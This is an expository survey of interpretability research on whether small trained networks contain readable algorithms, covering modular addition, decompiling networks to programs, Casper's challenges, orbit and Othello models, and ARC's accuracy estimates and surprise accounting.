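*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how training produces the waves in networks with 512 neurons and no attention that learn to add modulo 23. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows fastest, until it is the only one left. The paper compares this to a lottery and proves that it happens under simplified conditions.

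The sum can't be read reliably from a single neuron. With hundreds of neurons, all 11 possible frequencies appear, and the neurons at each frequency point in evenly spread directions, so their errors largely cancel, as in a majority vote. Because the neurons carry out the algorithm as a group, a person could examine any one of them in full without finding it.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on modular addition does not always end up with one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) describes the question of why gradient descent produces waves at all as not fully answered, and proposes an explanation based on the statistics of the training examples. Its method is meant to predict, before training begins, what structure the weights will form, which would be a much stronger test than explaining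 the structure afterwards.

The result does not depend on transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to add numbers shown as images. The model also grokked and used trigonometric identities to combine periodic waves.

### Multiplying and shuffling

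Networks that multiply modulo a prime number grokked, but a Fourier transform showed nearly every frequency at once, which some researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), so many frequencies appeared because the researchers used the usual transform, which suits addition, instead of the one that suits multiplication.

In multiplication modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 appears exactly once. Multiplying two of these numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷. The remainders repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ leaves the same remainder as 3¹, which is 3. Direct multiplication agrees, since 6 × 4 = 24 also leaves remainder 3. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent in this way, the network's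 waves reduced to a few frequencies and its algorithm became readable.

This is good evidence for the view that an opaque network may only need to be examined in a better way. The same weights that had looked disordered had a short description once the inputs were reordered. But mathematicians have known about this reordering for more than two centuries, and nobody has a comparable list of the right ways to rearrange the inputs of a language model.

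Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be done one after another and that can each be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea of adding angles to groups in general. Each operation in a finite group can be represented by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices matches doing one operation after the other. A rotation is the simplest case. In the paper's account, the network learns such matrices, multiplies them and compares the result with each possible answer.

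According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained in the same way on rearrangements and found that they rely instead on cosets, which are sets of related operations. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five cards move the first card to third place. If one of these is followed by any rearrangement that moves the card in third place to fifth, the first card ends up fifth, wherever the other four go. A few facts of this kind are enough to identify the combined rearrangement, so the network never has to multiply matrices.

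Both accounts could fit much of the same evidence. Any function on a finite group can be written in terms of the entries of its matrices, so a network that sorts rearrangements into cosets will also show matrix-like patterns. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues worked towards a unified account later in 2024. McCracken and colleagues prefer the coset account, which fits their own theory of modular addition, but concede that they have not tested the many groups between clock arithmetic and rearrangements. For some groups in which order doesn't matter, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training leads each neuron to a single wave and that the neurons then combine by majority vote. People may therefore agree that there is a readable algorithm but disagree about which one it is, and they need separate tests to choose between the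 explanations.

### From recurrent networks to Python

Experts worked out all these explanations by hand, which took a great deal of work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the process with MIPS, which turns a trained network into a Python program. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a small set of numbers that serves as memory.

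For each task, MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then tidies up the weights, because training usually ends with a messy set when a neater one would behave identically. For the network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483 when the tidying step was left out. When the step was included, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

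Next, MIPS examines every state the memory takes while the network runs. If the states fall into separate clusters, the network may be encoding whole numbers or binary digits. Suppose one memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so they could stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and increased by 0.2. After decoding the memory, MIPS tabulates how each state leads to the next and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

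The network that adds binary numbers had four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two binary digits. One was the next digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The resulting program adds the way children learn at school, carrying 1 whenever at least two of the three digits being added are 1. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program adds binary numbers correctly, including numbers not in the tests.

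MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Fourteen of the 32 only repeat an earlier number from the list or add up some of the numbers. MIPS failed on finding the largest or smallest number so far, identifying the most common number and checking whether brackets balance. It succeeded on addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and on keeping a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

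Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the memory states were close to a neat grid, but noise caused a few errors in the decoded table, so the search for an exact formula failed. In others, including those whose task was to find the most common number, the memory held continuous quantities and had no separate states to decode.

Every network in the test had perfect accuracy, and every task can be solved by a simple program of a few lines. The 30 failures are therefore weak evidence on whether simple algorithms exist. They show that a network can solve a simple task without storing anything in the form that a particular method requires.

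### Decompiling transformers

A more recent method allows for continuous quantities. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose basic operations match a transformer's. One operation selects which earlier positions to look at, another averages their contents, and a third transforms the result at each position.

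Huang and colleagues prove that a network can be translated into a program that behaves exactly like it, provided that one step that rescales the network's activity can be replaced by a simpler linear one. This program doesn't explain the network on its own, because its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. To simplify it, the method removes every piece that makes little difference and replaces learned tables of numbers with standard instructions such as "find the same symbol". They accept the shortened program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

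One recovered program finds the most common symbol in a string. It weights all positions equally to get each symbol's share of the string, then outputs the symbol with the largest share. For "abaac", the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c, so it outputs a. MIPS could not handle its networks for a similar task because they stored continuous values. The program takes only a few lines, though, in a language that includes averages. Some of the other recovered programs copy a string by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and some keep count of open brackets.

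The method often worked on transformers that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, and it failed on those that could not. This fits Lucius Bushnaq's argument that networks generalise because they contain something simple, and it is better evidence than the Occam bound because we can read the programs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that did not generalise rely on more entangled mechanisms. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since the failures could also come from the method. For instance, the rescaling step was easier to simplify in the networks that generalised.

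### Networks chosen because they looked solvable

These networks were all small. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 35,000 times as many weights as the one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. More importantly, researchers chose tasks that have short rules and whose mathematics they already knew. A simple algorithm for each task existed before training began, and the network had no arbitrary facts to store, such as street names or irregular verbs. The successes prove that gradient descent can produce a readable algorithm that nobody wrote. Because the tasks were selected this way, the successes can't show how often that happens when a network learns to predict human language.

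Nanda and colleagues point out that a single circuit solved their task, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder tasks. Michaud and colleagues picked tasks that they thought a recurrent network could learn, and dropped any on which training fell short of 100% accuracy. That was reasonable for testing whether MIPS could extract an algorithm, but it leaves out cases in which there may have been no correct algorithm to extract.

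This objection applies least to curve detectors, because they belong to a network trained on ordinary photographs. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they traced how these neurons combine simpler detectors for short lines. The response rises for lines that follow the curve and falls for lines that cut across it. The researchers then used these principles to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it also detected curves. Nobody had given the network a rule for curves, so they had discovered one that it learned while training for a complicated task. But curves have a simple geometry, and detecting them is only an early step towards recognising a dog or a car.

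Researchers also select which networks to analyze within a task. Zhong and colleagues studied networks that place numbers on circles, which they identified with a strict test. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or on a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks to future work.

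## Does a network trained on a simple rule learn that rule?

The researchers who explained modular addition had chosen the task themselves. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, set two challenges for other people to solve. He wrote two secret functions, used each to label a set of data, trained a small network on each set of labels and published the networks. To win, people had to work out the functions by looking inside the networks. Short rules had produced both sets of labels, so the open question was whether the networks had learned those rules.

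### Two secret functions

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within months, with very different results. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's function compared each image with one picture of the digit 1. Images very similar to it or very different from it belonged to class 1, and those in between belonged to class 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that 48 of the 200 neurons in the network's last hidden layer respond to images that look like that 1, and 31 respond to images that look like its negative, with black and white swapped. The other 121 do nothing useful. If either group responds strongly enough, the network outputs the label 1. A formula based on this account gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. The formula measures similarity differently from Casper's function, but the two measures are equivalent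 for pure black-and-white images. Casper calls this a clear win in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He regrets publishing the picture of the 1 as a hint, because one person used it to find the function without looking inside the network.

The second network was a transformer with one layer. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's function adds up points for each pair (x, y):

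- 3 points if x² < 200√y;
- −2 points if y² < 600√x;
- between −5 and 2 points that depend only on x (round x to the power 1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, and subtract 5);
- 5.5 points if x + y < 133 and the total so far is below −3.

The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. For the pair (30, 40), 900 is less than 1,265 and 1,600 is less than 3,286, so the pair gets 3 − 2 = 1 point. 30 to the power 1.5, rounded down, is 164, which leaves remainder 4, so the pair loses 1 point. The total is 0, so the label is 1.

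The network trained on half of the 12,769 pairs and got about 97% of the other half right. According to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, it did so without calculating anything like the rule. It had learned two scores for each value of x and two for each value of y. It added the first scores together, then the second scores, and answered 1 if both totals were high enough. This simplified version agreed with the network on 91.5% of pairs. They concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training examples in compressed form and interpolated between them. They argued that nobody could recover the rule from the weights because the network had never learned it.

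Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He considers it a counterexample to the belief that networks find programs that explain their data. He would also have liked to know why the network's mistakes were all near the curved boundaries between the classes.

A second researcher described the same network quite differently in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. In a grid of the labels with one row for each x, no row changes label more than twice. Row 30, for example, has 0s up to y = 20 and 1s after that. In this account, some neurons push the left or right part of a row towards one label, and others push the whole row. The sum of four of the 1,024 neurons matched the network's answer in 98.7% of cases. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected nothing of interest in the attention layer. The second researcher found that fixing all eight parts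 of that layer, called heads, at their average behaviour left 92.9% of the answers unchanged, and that fixing all but one particular head raised this to 97.1%. This researcher isn't certain of the account either, and later suggested that the network might recognise the row patterns but still interpolate to find where each row changes.

Neither account finds Casper's formula in the network. However, on such a small grid, a list of the labels is about as short as the formula. Casper's code is about 250 characters long, or 2,000 bits. A list of the 113 rows, with three bits for each row's pattern and seven for each of up to two changes, takes at most 113 × 17 = 1,921 bits and gets every label right. A network that had learned this list would have missed Casper's rule but still learned something just as short. So the challenge is good evidence that networks can miss the rule behind their data,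 but weaker evidence that what they learn instead is complicated.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

Newton's law of gravitation has a much bigger advantage over a list, since one equation covers every planet and star. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would learn the law from orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each body's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of that of assuming the planets don't move.

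Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, on examples of forces, and had it predict the forces at other points. They then applied symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, including these:

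F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The search recovered Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked. They conclude that the network relies on piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one universal law.

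The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network was given only positions, and a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a far heavier star. The network therefore had almost no way to infer the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training, so that only the distance still varied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The formula was still wrong, with F proportional to m₁/exp(r).

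But a bad result on this kind of test doesn't prove that a model lacks the law. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's coordinates and a few of the forces, without telling them that these numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. The answers were mostly poor, although any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked. The test shows whether a model applies a law to a new task unprompted, which is a stricter standard than having learned the law.

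### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol. The symbols start with random values, so the network has to learn from the data that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back from the trained values, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such inaccurate coordinates can't calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on their square.

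Using fewer intervals greatly improved the map. Liu and colleagues also fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, but adding random noise to the inputs during training largely prevented this. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than one that used symbols.

The network still did not work like Newton's law when it could see 100 earlier positions. Liu and colleagues could read the size, shape and direction of the orbit's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. When the network could see only the last two positions, the force could be read more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

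Two positions are enough for anyone who knows the force, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. It was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

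The network given 100 positions did not need this calculation. It predicted orbits more accurately than the network given two, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Judging the networks only by their predictions would therefore have favored the one further from Newton's law.

An ellipse is also a simple rule, so a network that seemed to have missed the law may have found a different compact description. Liu and colleagues' results therefore give the hidden-algorithm claim more support than Vafa and colleagues' do. But a network doesn't necessarily use a quantity just because researchers can read it from the network's activity. The simulations were also simpler, because every star had the same mass. If the stars' masses differed, two positions would not be enough, since they don't reveal how strongly the star pulls.

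Other researchers have tried to guide the network towards the physics. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the symbols but also trained a transformer to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though it did not use the estimates to make them. Adding a component that works with the distances and relative motion between bodies also helped. But better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long-range forecasts. These methods also supply part of the physics by hand, so their results are weaker evidence of what a network would discover alone. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes the more general method of training a transformer to predict its own next internal state along with the next symbol.

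### A thousand patterns on an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then change colour. A short program can track the board and list the legal moves.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from the move lists of random games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet only about one in ten thousand of its top predictions is illegal. *Emergent World Representations* reported that the network represents the board internally, and that researchers could change its predictions by editing this representation. Later researchers found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to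 move, as recounted in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). A weighted sum of the network's activity reveals the state of a square with over 99% accuracy.

To test whether that accuracy came only from remembering who placed each disc, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared it with the accuracy possible on an imaginary board where discs never change colour. The weighted sum achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline, so the network must also keep track of the colour changes. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), networks trained on several variants of the rules also represent the board this way.

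The network seems to update the board differently from a person. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. This is wrong if B4 or C4 has a disc of the other colour, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

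The network finds legal moves using neurons that recognise patterns, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one's own. Neurons in three of the layers detected 75% of the board's 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly, and 91% by a looser standard. The team could not rule out that the network also contains a short algorithm, but thinks a collection of heuristics is more likely.

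Later work has explained only part of how the network works. Singh and colleagues found that short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer reasonably well. For most squares, switching off the neurons that detect a particular pattern nearly eliminated the probability of a move allowed by that pattern in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% for moves allowed by a different pattern. The neurons clearly matter, but the network must have other ways to find the move. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes how the attention layers copy the colours of discs from earlier moves, and offers mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons encode interpretable rules.

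All this may not count as complicated, because a one-sentence rule can generate the 1,036 patterns: start from any square, go in any of eight directions, pass over one or more of the opponent's discs and reach one of your own. A commenter on the 2024 report points out that a fast circuit for addition also looks like a mass of unrelated local operations. If a short rule generates all of OthelloGPT's local rules, the network might still be running a simple algorithm in parallel. Nobody has shown that such a rule covers the unexplained neurons or the many rules for tracking the board.

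Another commenter notes that the obvious method updates the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. It may therefore be unable to follow that method, however long it trains.

Networks trained on Othello can also represent something without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a network with one layer represents the board, but that only deeper networks use the board to make predictions. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the board, the networks often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Their original training had only required them to distinguish boards with different legal moves. That training still helped with other tasks. After further training, a transformer first trained to predict moves could tell which player had more discs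 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

### When does training find the rule?

A network trained on data that follow a short rule does not necessarily learn a short rule, and good results don't show what it has learned. The same is true of AI agents that learn to simulate their surroundings. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Some earned high rewards even though their internal simulations went wrong within a few steps. The researchers also made one type of agent plan with its simulation alone, without the parts that had learned which actions earn rewards. When this agent had learned from images, its rewards fell sharply on two of the three tasks.

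A network seems more likely to learn the rule when nothing easier works nearly as well. On Casper's grid, a missing label is usually the same as its neighbours', so interpolation was enough for 97% accuracy. In modular addition, a network that memorises its training examples does badly on the rest, and weight decay penalises the weights needed to store memorised answers. The preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured may help in such cases, but it favours any simple function that fits the data well, such as an ellipse for an orbit, whether or not that function is the underlying rule.

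The network must also be able to compute the rule. Its inputs have to contain the information the rule needs, in a form the network can use. The orbit network had neither the planets' masses nor an accurate map. A network also needs enough layers to carry out the rule's steps in sequence, or a way to do them in parallel.

The evidence for most of these conditions comes from comparing tasks that differ in many ways, so it is hard to say how much each condition matters. The evidence is clearest for restricting the network's input, because Liu and colleagues varied the number of earlier positions the network received and found that it shifted from fitting ellipses to computing forces.

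## How completely can the smallest networks be explained?

A simple algorithm could more plausibly go unfound in the orbit and Othello networks, which have millions of weights, than in a network whose weights fit on one page. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each, trained on small tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands one network with 32 weights. It does not fully understand the next largest it has studied closely, which has 432.

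The task is easy to program, but it is hard to work out how the network does it. For a list `x` of ten numbers, the 39-character Python expression `sorted(range(10),key=x.__getitem__)[-2]` finds the position of the second-largest.

### Two ways to grade an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grades an explanation by how well it accounts for a network's performance. The explanation has to lead to a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for something like accuracy, deduced from the weights rather than extrapolated from examples. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Extrapolating from those inputs would give an average of 1. In a mechanistic estimate, as ARC describes it, the 100 results count only for those 100 inputs until someone finds a reason in the weights why the others should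 give 1 too. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Running the 432-weight network once takes about 2,900 multiplications. Testing it on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do in under a second, and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always get at least as close with the same amount of computation, given suitable advice about the network's structure. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks.

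The other yardstick is surprise accounting, which the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts what had to turn out right for the explanation to hold. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on the side you called.

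The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is like a coin toss that came up "true", so the total surprise is 256 bits. Someone might then notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of the four combinations it can receive. That observation costs one bit, and the total falls to

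1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits

The circuit has two halves, and the second computes the opposite of the first. Checking this takes another 22 bits, one for each of the 15 pairs of places where a NOT gate could be and the 7 pairs of AND and OR gates. A statement or its opposite is always true, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. If only one in 2⁴⁰ settings of the weights performs well enough, that number is 40. This standard does not assume that the network contains a simple algorithm. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

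### A network with ten weights

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to say which is smaller. It has two neurons, a and b, that serve as its memory. After studying the trained network, ARC built a tidier version by hand that is always right:

after x₀: a = max(0, x₀) and b = max(0, −x₀)

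after x₁: a′ = max(0, x₁ − a + b) and b′ = max(0, −x₁ + a − b)

score for the first position: a′ − b′

score for the second position: b′ − a′

If the numbers are 3 and 5, a is 3 and b is 0 after the first step. After the second, a′ is 5 − 3 = 2 and b′ is 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general a − b equals x₀, so the network subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign to pick a position.

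The trained network has less tidy weights. ARC first rescaled its neurons, without changing what the network does, so that each new number enters the memory multiplied by exactly 1 or −1. The second step is then

a′ = max(0, x₁ − pa + qb) and b′ = max(0, −x₁ + ra − sb)

where p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The second position's score minus the first's always has the form c₀x₀ − c₁x₁, with c₀ and c₁ positive, and it should be positive exactly when x₀ is larger.

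The values of c₀ and c₁ depend on which neurons are active. The plane with axes x₀ and x₁ divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, only one of a′ and b′ is above zero, and the network always gives the right answer. In the other two, both are above zero. These two wedges contain the diagonal x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so the network is reliable there only if c₀ and c₁ are almost equal. In these wedges, c₀ and c₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

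This small mismatch tilts the network's dividing line away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong for inputs between the two lines, which form a thin sliver on each side of the origin. The test numbers come from a normal distribution, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the error rate is about

2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The calculated rate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

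ARC counts the surprise of the explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of p, q, r and s is larger or smaller than 1;
- 4 bits for which of c₀ and c₁ is larger in each of the four safe wedges;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of c₀ and c₁ in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. The true figure may be slightly lower. In the safe wedges, the ratio of c₀ to c₁ is p, q, r or s, so the 4 bits in the middle term seem to count the same facts twice. ARC thinks about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, since training probably had to make the two constants nearly equal. The network contains a simple algorithm, and the explanation also predicts how often the network gives a wrong answer.

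### From 32 weights to 432

The 32-weight network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking it wedge by wedge would take too many steps for ARC to accept the result as an explanation. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check could cover several cases. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that require different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure than before that they fully understand the network, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

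The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, although many of these cannot occur. There are still too many to check one by one, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 records by how much the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. A list that begins 3, 1, 5, 4 gives these values:

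| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 uses both values to calculate how far the latest number is below the largest so far. After the 4, this difference is 1. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest. After the 4, it leaves out the 5, and since 4 is the largest of the remaining numbers, its value is 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that.

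A sensible way to approach the task is to leave out one number at a time and find the largest of the rest. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, leaving out each number in turn gives 5, 5, 4 and 5. The result changes only when the largest number is left out, and it is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. It calculates all ten of these maximums for a list of ten numbers and is 99% accurate.

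The hand-built network performs the task better than the trained one but does not explain how the trained one works. It has six more neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to its own. Of the 16 trained neurons, only the five described above have a clear role, and most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, with more serious errors for the more complex neurons. Someone who used the hand-built network as an explanation would expect 99% accuracy, or 100% if they used the line of Python. Neither explanation shows why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time or which lists it gets wrong.

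ARC challenged readers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. One reader found that four of the neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared (R² of 0.992). Another set every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The network therefore seems to have a sound method for the two largest numbers, and its mistakes come from interference by the other eight.

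The second reader also found that the network's memory moves along a spiral with each step, and that its position on the spiral shows where in the list a number appeared. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Switching off almost any neuron made the network much less accurate. These discoveries about how the network works rest partly on observing its activity, but ARC's challenge requires deducing the same patterns from the weights. The reader later posted a fuller analysis but was unsure whether it met that requirement.

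Nobody seems to have published a solution since. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called it challenging to produce good estimates for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

### Proofs that cover every input

Mathematical proof is a stricter way to test an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Judging by its dimensions, each network has 8,320 weights. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

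The mechanism is easy to describe. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest usually dominates. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Each strategy is a calculation on the weights that gives a figure the network's accuracy cannot fall below. Three of them show the pattern:

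| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike and assume the worst for each part separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy works because of how attention combines numbers. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from the numbers in a longer one, it must also be right on the longer one. This small amount of understanding made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points, and some variants guaranteed only 0.0003%.

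Gross and colleagues found that accounts more faithful to a network's weights gave better guarantees of its accuracy. One account treats attention as depending only on the size of the number. The more closely a network's attention fitted this account, the higher the guaranteed accuracy, even for proofs of the same length. Shorter proofs also left less of the behaviour unexplained. This is good evidence that understanding a network can replace checking it case by case.

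The shortest proofs failed because of small deviations that look like noise. The network computes its attention by multiplying several grids of numbers together, and each grid is close to a simple pattern but deviates from it slightly. These deviations mostly cancel in the multiplication. A prover who doesn't know why they cancel has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way, so the proof must allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. The same thing happened in modular addition, where the provable limit on the error was far larger than the actual error.

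Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, there may be no short proof that a network's main algorithm works in that network, even when the algorithm is simple, because the proof would also have to cover all the noise.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its alternative is to assume no further structure until someone points it out, as mathematicians do with the digits of pi. Researchers who traced the curve detectors in an image network made a similar assumption, that no other neuron was cancelling the ones they had studied. Conclusions based on such assumptions can be wrong, but they don't require ruling out every hidden interaction among the weights. When ARC applied the method to one of the transformers that find the largest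 number, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A method that assumes a network has no structure should work best when the network has none. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues could beat sampling in wide networks with random weights. Each unit in these networks adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its total nearly follows a normal distribution, and their method only has to correct for the largest deviations.

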